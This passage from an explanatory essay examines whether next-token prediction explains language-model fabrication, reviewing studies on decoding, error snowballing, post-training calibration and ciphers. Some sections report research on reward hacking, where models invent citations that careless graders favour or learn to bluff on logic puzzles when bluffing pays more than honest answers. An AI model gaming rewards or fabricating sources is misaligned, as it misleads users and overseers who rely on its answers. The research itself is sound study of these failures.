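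The example is artificial, but it shows that the literal reading gives no general way to predict whether a model will fabricate an answer. With the same information missing, the same model can fabricate every time or never, depending on the decoding rule and on how people usually word the answer.

### What sampling does to factual errors

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured the effect of the decoding rule on base models with up to 530 billion weights. They had the models continue short factual prompts, then counted how many of the named entities in each continuation, such as people and places, did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

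| Model | Decoding rule | Entities not in the article | Continuations ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 billion weights | Greedy | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| 530 billion weights | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 33.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.3 billion weights | Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| 1.3 billion weights | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| 1.3 billion weights | Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 7.1% |

Greedy decoding made fewer errors than sampling at every model size, the opposite of what the literal reading predicts. But given a sentence about a symptom of lung cancer, the largest model under greedy decoding wrote the same statistic about new diagnoses over and over. Such repetition may explain part of greedy decoding's advantage, since a text that repeats one safe sentence has fewer chances to be wrong.

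Factual-nucleus sampling, which Lee and colleagues proposed, is a compromise. A sentence can begin in many ways without being false, but once it has reached "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true. The method therefore reduces the randomness as a sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence, the nucleus is

pₜ = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)}

With the table's settings of p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the nucleus shrinks from 0.9 to 0.81 at the second token and reaches its floor of 0.3 at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence starts. This brought the error rate close to that of greedy decoding and produced much less repetition than greedy decoding does.

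With greedy decoding, which removes the randomness, about a fifth of the largest model's entities were still unsupported. For example, it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Both write fiction, and the model had apparently linked the wrong one to the film. Sampling differently can't reliably fix this error, because the wrong name has the highest probability.

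Changing the training helped more. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model further on Wikipedia, adding the article's title to each sentence and computing the loss only on the second half of the sentence. With nucleus sampling unchanged, its error rate fell from 33.3% to 18.3%, lower than its earlier rate with greedy decoding. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, further training on Wikipedia without these changes made almost no difference. The training reading would therefore be better if it specified which tokens the model was trained to predict, and with what context.

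Later methods alter the probabilities before choosing a token. *DoLa* (2023) compares the predictions of a model's earlier and later layers and favours tokens whose probability rises between them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) reports a method that beat ordinary decoding and nearly all competing methods on LLaMA3-8B. With this method, the model still picked the right answer to only 41.7% of the single-answer questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

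### Temperature in newer models

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. The models answered questions about long collections of documents that Roig's software had generated from a database of invented facts. Some questions were about things the documents never mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

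Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, compared four temperature settings in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 combinations and the lowest fabrication rate in 42. These results mildly favour temperature zero, which would have come first in about 22 or 23 combinations if temperature made no difference. But Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models, because one of the three higher settings had the lowest fabrication rate in the other 48.

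The effect is also small. With the shortest document collections, the best and worst temperatures for a model typically differed by about 2 points of overall accuracy. By contrast, the lowest fabrication rate ranged from 1.2% to 78.3% across models. Temperature mattered little in other tests too. In *MemoReason* (2026), OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on questions with factual content was 69.7% at temperature zero and 69.4% at 0.5. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) cites an earlier study in which varying the temperature from 0 to 1.6 had no significant effect on problem-solving accuracy.

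Roig did find one failure that greedy decoding clearly makes worse. With long documents, some models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 14.1% of responses at temperature zero, 6.3% at 0.7 and 2.1% at 1. Once the repeated phrase is the most likely continuation, greedy decoding keeps choosing it, whereas sampling eventually draws something else. We can use the literal reading of the slogan to predict when this failure will happen and what would make it rarer, so it explains repetition well, and much better than it explains invented facts.

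Sampling helps little when the model gives most of its probability to one wrong answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) drew ten responses to questions that models had answered confidently and wrongly. At temperatures up to 0.5, the same false name appeared in at least 82% of the responses. At 0.7, it appeared in 68% of Mistral's responses and 72% of Qwen's, and the right name appeared in fewer than 7.1%. At a temperature of 1, the false name became less common, but the text became incoherent and the answers were no more accurate.

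This helps reconcile two opposite complaints. Lee and colleagues blame the randomness of sampling for factual errors, while a survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), lists greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures among the causes. Favouring the top token helps when that token is right and does harm when it is wrong. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats a low temperature as a way to make output more repeatable, not as a way to prevent errors caused by missing or incorrect knowledge.

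Users of some commercial models can no longer run the test. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message that GPT-5-mini returns for any temperature except the default of 1. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores settings for temperature and nucleus sampling. A model that samples at a temperature of 1 often writes a token other than the most likely one, so the literal reading misdescribes it.

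### Comparing several samples

Sampling can also help to detect errors. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The software draws several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten samples give ten different birthdays, H is ln 10, or 2.3. If all ten name Paris in different wordings, they form one group and H is zero. Grouping by meaning matters because ordinary entropy would count the different wordings as disagreement.

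This works well for a birthday the model has never seen, because the model spreads its probability over many dates, but it works badly when the samples agree on a false answer. If nine samples out of ten give the same wrong name, H is only 0.33, and the answer looks reliable. Orgad and colleagues' probes also had trouble with wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

### Errors that lead to more errors

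The model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output, so an early mistake can cause later ones. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and justified this with the equation 13 × 745 = 9,677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

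Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. More than 95% of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. When the answer was wrong, the researchers took the false claim from the explanation and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could therefore have avoided many of these claims, and seem to have generated them to fit the answer they had already given.

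The accuracy figures, 39.9% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4, need careful interpretation because every question in a set had the same correct answer. For the primes it was "Yes", so a model that leaned towards "No" would fail most of that set.

The output reading helps explain these errors once we add two details. A Transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, too little to test whether a large number is prime. English speakers also tend to give the answer before the reasons. Together these make the model give an answer before it has done the computation it needs. Changing the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 barely helped, since either "Yes" or "No" would still come first. Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut them to at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights.

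That result counts against the argument that errors compound with length, since the models wrote more and made fewer mistakes. The formula behind that argument, (1 − ε)^L, also leaves out recovery from errors. Suppose instead that a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and, once it has gone wrong, a 10% chance at each token of correcting the mistake. As the answer grew longer, the share of the time the model spent in error would level off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%.

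Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 admit a mistake and revise its answer in only a few cases. They suggested training models on examples of backtracking, in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and the right one. Newer reasoning models often review their earlier steps before answering, so the assumption that models don't recover from mistakes fits them less well.

Long factual answers still get worse as they go on. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the share of unsupported claims at the start and end of responses. On one benchmark, that share rose from 63% to about 72% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 11% to about 28% for the much larger Qwen3-32B. The larger model was more reliable in the ordinary sense, since it was more accurate at the end of its answers than the smaller one was at the beginning. Chakrabarti describes bigger models as less reliable because their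 error rates grow more relative to where they start.

Chakrabarti also measured how often one unsupported claim followed another. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and in the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely. The first figure is broadly consistent with the view in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) that deviations carry forward roughly unchanged. The second suggests that errors lead to further errors, although neighbouring claims might also both be wrong because they concern an obscure part of the topic.

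An intervention helps to separate these explanations. For each candidate token x, Chakrabarti compared the model's probability with that of a stronger model:

δ(x) = log p_model(x) − log p_stronger(x)

Where the two models disagreed strongly, Chakrabarti adjusted the probabilities so that δ varied less across candidates, without changing its average. Unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Making the adjustment only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. So the choice of tokens after a mistake affects whether another follows. But the method requires the stronger model's probabilities at every step, and some of the improvement may come from what that model has learned.

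Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for those that began a run. After the first invented claim, the model's samples vary less in meaning because they all continue from the same false statement.

### Models that don't write from left to right

If writing one token after another caused fabrication, a model that writes in a different order should avoid it. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two diffusion base models with left-to-right base models of similar size. It paired LLaDA with LLaMA-3, which has a similar design, and Dream with Qwen2.5, whose weights Dream's developers used to start its training.

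| Model | Writing order | Wrong, among questions answered | Right, among all questions | Treated invented things as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 85.9% | 10.3% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 3.9% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 89.1% | 9.1% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |

The diffusion models fabricated more in both pairs. Models can therefore fabricate without writing left to right, which supports Kalai and colleagues' view that fabrication comes from fitting a model to the distribution of language. Diffusion models also learn by predicting missing tokens in ordinary text, so the training reading of "it's just next-token prediction" applies to them with only a small change of wording.

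The comparison doesn't show that diffusion itself causes more errors. Turning Qwen2.5 into Dream required further training, which may have changed what the model could recall. Neither diffusion model had been trained to fill in blocks as long as those in the test. In practice, LLaDA filled in its blanks mostly from left to right. Neither model could revise a token once it had filled it in, so early mistakes stayed in the text much as they do in an ordinary model.

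Diffusion models also have their own failures. A model may fill in a common token, such as a number, near the end of the text and then build an unrelated mathematics problem around it. Guo and Tan found this in 58% of a sample of Dream's broken outputs. On long encyclopedia-style answers, Dream improved steadily as the steps increased from 128 to 1,024, while LLaDA did not.

### Looking further ahead than the next token

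A model that writes one token at a time can still plan later ones. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. With greedy decoding, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether Claude chose "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line.

They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break before the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. The plan also affected words in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted the comparison that "like" introduces, so "like" was the most likely next token partly because of a word at least three tokens away. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended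 the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented this as contrary to the idea that models are only sophisticated autocomplete. It does contradict that idea, but it is compatible with training on next-token prediction, which rewards looking ahead. A comment on the LessWrong post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives a simpler example. A model needs some information about the noun that follows to begin the answer "An astronomer" with "An" instead of "A".

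Planning is far from universal. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of many sizes. In all three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, but replacing those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that the larger Qwen3 models prepare a rhyming word in advance but do little to shape the rest of the line to lead up to it.

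*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, from December 2025, gives a general reason why training on single tokens can produce longer structure. Its theorem concerns a checker that reads a passage and the k tokens after it, and flags errors such as a bracket that never closes. The checker's advantage is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than real ones. For recurrent neural networks, an older design than the Transformer, the paper proves that minimising the next-token loss can produce a network against which no checker up to a given size has an advantage greater than ε. The network's size grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

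The proof uses a successful checker to build a better model. If the checker has an advantage of α, the new model multiplies the probability of each continuation it flags by e^(−α) and rescales the rest. Doing this in suitably spaced blocks of k tokens lowers the average next-token loss by at least α²/(4k). With an advantage of 0.1 and k = 50, the improvement is 0.00005 per token. If a slightly larger network can't reduce the loss by that much, no such checker exists. An error that shows up only over 50 tokens therefore affects the next-token loss.

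This partly answers the claim that small errors must accumulate as a document gets longer. The guarantee covers only the k tokens that follow a real passage, but a model writing a long answer soon has to continue its own text. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss for a network of the chosen size, and its bound on running time grows exponentially with k.

Writing in order can still make a task harder. Someone writing a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model given that beginning must factor the number. Cryptographers generally assume that factoring is infeasible for large enough numbers.

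The theorem also does not guarantee true statements about obscure people. A small checker can detect bad grammar or a wrong sum, but it would have to store the right birthday to detect a wrong one. If there are more birthdays than it can store, a model can invent the rest and still pass the check.

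## Fake citations on request

Citations have a regular form, so readers can't tell an invented one from a real one by its form alone. Lawyers have submitted invented ones to courts. Next-token prediction seems to explain these inventions well, because the most likely text after a request for a source is something that looks like a source. That explanation should apply to both base models and assistants, since both predict tokens. But in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026), Zain Naboulsi gave both kinds of model the same requests and got very different results.

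Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to track. The people and programs that grade answers may prefer ones that look well sourced, and they seldom check whether the sources exist. Training on such grades could teach a model to invent sources. The rival explanation, close to "it's just next-token prediction", is that the model doesn't know a suitable reference and writes a plausible substitute.

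### The questions and the models

Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before asking any model a question. This makes it harder to choose the most favorable comparison afterwards.

The 900 questions fall into three groups of 300. The first concerns well-known works, such as Supreme Court opinions with at least 100 later citations. The second concerns real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and the third concerns works that don't exist. Each group covers US federal case law, academic research and medicine equally. If missing information alone causes fabrication, the second and third groups should give similar results, because a model is unlikely to recall an obscure work and can't recall one that doesn't exist.

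Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They come from three series, two built on Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and one on OLMo 2 (13 billion). Each series has a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final release.

Every model answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, one added a request for at least two academic citations, one added a note that admitting uncertainty was better than citing a wrong source, and one added a request for at least three substantial paragraphs. This gave 43,200 answers, all generated with greedy decoding.

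Software looked up each citation in legal and scholarly databases, and a language model with web search reviewed the ones the databases didn't confirm. An answer counted as a fabrication if at least one of its citations was fake, and as honest if it had no citations.

Naboulsi checked 150 of the results by hand. About 78% of the citations the system marked as fake were fake, and the system caught about 78% of the fakes. Naboulsi was the only annotator, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute rates.

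### More citations after post-training

On the obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. The table shows the raw rates for all questions and prompts. The last column shows roughly what share of the answers that cite anything contain a fake citation.

| Series | Stage | Cites anything | Has a fake citation | Has a fake, if it cites anything |
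|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 13B | Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 63% |

The base models seldom fabricated citations, mainly because they seldom gave any. About half of their answers that included citations contained a fake one. That share was clearly higher for the assistants in only one series, so most of the increase in fake citations came from models citing more often. The comparison is rough because base models and assistants may cite on different questions.

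Most of the rise came before the models received any training on preferences or rewards. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabrication were about 10 times higher after fine-tuning on example answers and about 17 times higher after each of the two later stages. For instance, multiplying the odds by 10 turns a rate of 5% into 34%. Fine-tuning on examples normally uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on text that shows an assistant answering questions. The early rise therefore counts against reward hacking as the main cause and supports the training reading of the slogan, provided that someone specifies what text the model learned to predict.

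### Asking for sources

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi added the request for citations, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models (up 39.5 points) but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the three base models (down 8.3 points). The two changes differ by 47.8 points, and the difference was above 40 points in all three domains.

The fabrication rate fell in base models because they mostly stopped citing anything, so the fall doesn't show that they are careful. It also didn't fall in every base model. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why this base model behaves like an assistant. Across all fifteen checkpoints, the changes in base and post-trained models differed by 41.5 points, and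 the rise in post-trained models was almost the same as before.

Length alone doesn't explain the effect, though a longer answer has more room for citations. Post-trained models fabricated citations in 73.8% of answers when asked for citations, compared with 45.5% when asked for several paragraphs, a gap of about 28 points. This gap includes a correction Naboulsi made after a hand check found that 8 of 20 citations accepted by the databases were fake. Without the correction, the gap is 12.6 points, still well above the 5-point threshold the study set in advance.

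The raw rates for the twelve checkpoints, with base and post-trained models combined, show how much the prompt matters for each type of question.

| Works asked about | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty allowed | Long answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Obscure but real | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Non-existent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

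Asking for citations increased fabrication most on questions about well-known works, possibly because the prompt required at least two citations, so a model that could correctly cite one suitable work still had to supply another. For non-existent works, asking for a long answer produced even more fabrication than asking for citations. Telling models they could admit uncertainty reduced fabrication in every group, most of all for non-existent works.

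The model used the same weights and greedy decoding for all four prompts. The claim that it picks the most likely token therefore fits every answer equally well and doesn't explain why the rates differ.

### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't recall it. Neither of two analyses found this. In the first, the odds of a fabrication rose by a factor of about 2.4 per stage, and the extra factor for obscure works was 1.09, statistically indistinguishable from 1. In the second, which used fifteen checkpoints, the extra factor was 0.93, slightly below 1 rather than above it as predicted. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so its result was inconclusive. The second had an 83% chance, which makes it better evidence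 against the prediction.

We can infer less from this result about reward hacking in general. A grader who never checks sources can't distinguish a fake citation to an obscure work from one to a nonexistent work. If such graders had taught models to fabricate, we might expect fabrication to rise broadly, which is roughly what happened.

### A probe and a citation counter

Naboulsi also looked for signs of fake citations inside the post-trained 8-billion-weight model. A probe trained on general true and false statements reached an AUROC of 0.947 on new general statements but only 0.434 on citations, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations reached 0.886 on citations from other questions. A similar probe for question difficulty reached only 0.522, so the citation probe was not simply detecting hard questions. The model's activations at a citation therefore contain information about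 whether it is fake, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information.

In the last experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple scorer to test whether a careless grader would favour the models that fabricate. The scorer used four surface features of the citations in an answer: how many there are, whether the format is right, and whether the authors and venues look plausible. It didn't check whether the cited works exist. It scored the post-trained OLMo model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. The scores therefore depended mainly on the number of citations and hardly on how convincing the details were. No developer used this scorer as a reward model, so the result shows only that a grader of this kind would favour fabrication.

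Following instructions could produce the same results without reward hacking. Developers train assistants to do what users ask, and an assistant that always supplies two citations will invent some when it doesn't know two. The control for length doesn't rule this out. Naboulsi also didn't change the rewards during training, which would test for reward hacking directly, and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. The study covers only open models with 8 to 72 billion weights, so the rates may not hold for the leading commercial models.

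### Post-training in both directions

The loss of calibration that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023 has since appeared in many open models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models' probabilities into ten bands and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but widened the gap from about 6 points to 19. Using the chat format widened it to 22.

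*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why some kinds of training preserve calibration and others don't. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. As Kalai and colleagues showed for pretraining, correcting a model's miscalibration lowers its next-token loss, so training on that loss tends to remove the miscalibration. Fine-tuning on example answers uses this loss, but training on preferences or rewards generally doesn't. In one series of models based on Mistral 7B, the base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version trained on preferences.

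Poor calibration doesn't always mean more fabrication. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their sampled answers often differed, but on school-level problems the most common answer was almost always right.

Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't already know can also encourage it to fabricate. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues further trained the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the model answered without searching for information.

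| Further training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.8% | 53.1% |
| Correct answers as examples | 24.8% | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| "I don't know" as the example where the model never succeeded | 19.9% | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 48.5% | 20.5% |

Training on correct answers led to more errors and fewer right answers. The model had learned to answer every question, including those it couldn't answer correctly. Rewarding only right answers also eliminated abstention, as it had in the KARL experiments, but this time the error rate rose instead of falling. The three-way reward cut errors by more than half and lowered accuracy by only about one point.

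Training a model to reason can have the same side effect. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) rewarded four models for solving mathematics problems. This training could cut the models' rate of declining unanswerable problems by more than 80%, since declining never earned a reward. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those. Although the new examples were all mathematical, Llama 3.1 8B declined 70% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1% with the standard training. A small mathematics model improved much less, from 16% to 35%. The answerable test questions were also all mathematical, so the study doesn't show how many ordinary factual questions the models would wrongly decline.

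More recent work on reasoning models reports the same problem with rewarding only the final answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) calls the resulting loss of calibration well known, and proposes rewarding right answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong ones for disagreeing. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead penalised unsupported reasoning steps, which reduced fabrication without lowering accuracy.

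### Changing the reward during training

Naboulsi's study lacked an experiment that changes the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports one, though it uses logic puzzles and code instead of citations. In the puzzles, a small model must answer whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. If it answers "no", it must list everything that does follow, and a checker verifies the list. If it answers "yes", it receives a reward b even without a valid proof.

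When the true answer is "no", answering "yes" is a bluff that always pays b. An honest answer pays r, but only if the list is correct, which happens with probability p. Honesty therefore pays better on average when

p × r > b

One of the models had p = 0.77 before this training. With b = 1 and r = 1.2, honesty earns an average reward of 0.92, which is less than bluffing earns. With r = 1.4, honesty earns 1.08, which is more. The researchers tested this rule in seven settings, including code and school mathematics. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving honest verdicts on at most 20% of the relevant problems. In the code setting, however, the share of honest verdicts in runs with a ratio of 1.25 first fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

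Just below a ratio of 1, the result depended on the checker. At 0.95, four training runs with the checker first became less honest and then recovered, giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the answer was "no". Four other runs used a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four ended in bluffing. The checker rewarded better lists, so the model's success rate rose until honest verdicts again brought more reward than bluffing. The lottery gave the model no incentive to improve its lists.

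In the models that ended up bluffing, a probe trained before the rewards began could still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle, with an AUROC of at least 0.92. These models had kept the relevant information, so ignorance can't fully explain their answers. Rewarding citations that nobody checks would be similar, but the experiment doesn't show that such a reward produced the fake citations in Naboulsi's study.

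### Predicting what an assistant would say

The slogan's best defence is that a post-trained model still predicts text, but now predicts what a helpful assistant would say. Such an assistant would give two sources when asked for two, so a model that can't produce two real ones generates plausible ones to make up the number. This explains why a model can mix real and invented details about the same person without any motive to mislead. It also fits Naboulsi's finding that most of the rise came from fine-tuning on an assistant's answers.

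However, we could already predict most of this from the training and the prompt. If developers train a model on helpful answers and a user then asks for citations, we would expect citations whether or not we think of the model as predicting a character. The defence adds something only if it helps us predict a result that we couldn't have guessed from the examples, the rewards and the request.

The explanation has some success. If models fabricate when the assistant is supposed to know more than the model does, narrowing that gap should reduce fabrication. Wei and colleagues narrowed it by making "I don't know" the example answer to questions that the model had failed 256 times. Errors fell from 53.1% to 33.5%, although right answers also fell.

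A more distinctive success comes from researchers at Anthropic, who trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit its rewards but don't demonstrate it. These documents could make the behaviour more or less common. A description could plausibly have this effect if a model learns what kind of assistant it is supposed to portray, but an account based only on imitated answers and rewards wouldn't obviously predict it. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

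In other cases the defence is too flexible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own or as the user's, and asked how confident the models were in it. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. We could explain this by saying that an assistant would naturally stand by its own answer. But *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also cites evidence that training on human feedback makes models shift their confidence to agree with the user, and an assistant might plausibly do that too. So we can't use the defence to predict which tendency will be stronger.

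The same is true of abstention. An honest assistant would say that it has no source, while an eager one would supply something. Both are familiar characters, and we can't predict from the defence which one a given model will imitate. It also doesn't explain why Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson but credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper by other people, since the same assistant answered both times.

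The word "predicts" also becomes less literal after training on preferences or rewards, because the model's probabilities no longer forecast any body of text. A defender's reply that they predict an unusually confident assistant is weak, since nearly any set of probabilities would predict some assistant in that sense.

The checker and lottery runs are a harder test of the next-token explanation. Both began with the same model, puzzles and average reward, so asking what an assistant would say gives the same prediction for both. Yet only the checker group recovered its honesty. A defender can reply that the lottery group learned to predict an assistant that bluffs. This may be a fair description, but it comes only after the result. Bottman and Oblomkov could say beforehand which group would have a chance to recover, because they knew that only the checker gave higher rewards for better answers.

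## Ciphers, letter counts and a wrong cosine

A model that invents a citation usually lacks a fact, but models also make mistakes when the question contains everything needed to answer it, such as when they decode a message, count the letters in a word or read a sign in a photograph. One group of these mistakes provides the best evidence for the slogan, because researchers used the idea of next-word prediction to work out in advance which questions models would get wrong.

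### Likely and unlikely messages in the same cipher

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The best-known version online is rot-13, a shift of 13, which puzzle forums use to hide hints. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, so someone who can decode one sentence should be able to decode any other of the same length.

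McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted that language models would be less consistent. Training on text prediction favours the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate message fits the coded text. The second is how common that message would be as ordinary writing. If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every candidate except the right one, and the second wouldn't matter. Neural networks are rarely that exact, so several candidates keep some probability, and the more common ones have an advantage.

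In one rot-13 test, GPT-4 should have decoded a phrase as names that "were chanted for security reasons", but it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13 the two words are "punatrq" and "punagrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coded text fits "chanted" nine times better than "changed", but "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. The odds then favour "changed" by 50 to 9. On messages of this kind, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the likelier sentence more often than the right one.

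For the main experiment, McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made unlikely ones by replacing some of the words and shuffling the result, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They measured likelihood with GPT-2, so the measure didn't depend on the answers of the models they were testing. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

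| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The same effect appeared when models counted the words in a list. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which people write more often than the numbers around them. GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in text (0.84) than with its size (0.70).

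McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks, because training gives them less practice. The most common cipher shifts in a large collection of web text are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with those shifts and fewer than 3% with any other. When it was given a message about a professor, encoded with a shift of 10, it answered "To be or not to be". GPT-4 was also much better at calculating (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31.

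The question's probability mattered much less, except when models had to give a public figure's birthday. This exception fits the theory, since nobody can work out a birthday from a name.

These results meet the standard for an explanation better than any other evidence for the slogan. Researchers can use the theory to predict which messages a model will get wrong, and they can make the errors rarer by changing the message while keeping the cipher the same. But the theory is the training reading with two important additions, what text the model learned from and why its decoding is inexact. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, even if it wasn't trained to predict the next word. They tested assistants without comparing them to their base models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining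 from that of later training.

The results count against the view that language models do nothing but predict the next token. A tally of which words usually follow which would almost never produce a scrambled sentence about dogs and a jungle, yet GPT-4 decoded 13% of such messages correctly. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the preprint of the study, says it is surprising that a next-word predictor can handle rot-13 at all.

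### Ciphers and reasoning models

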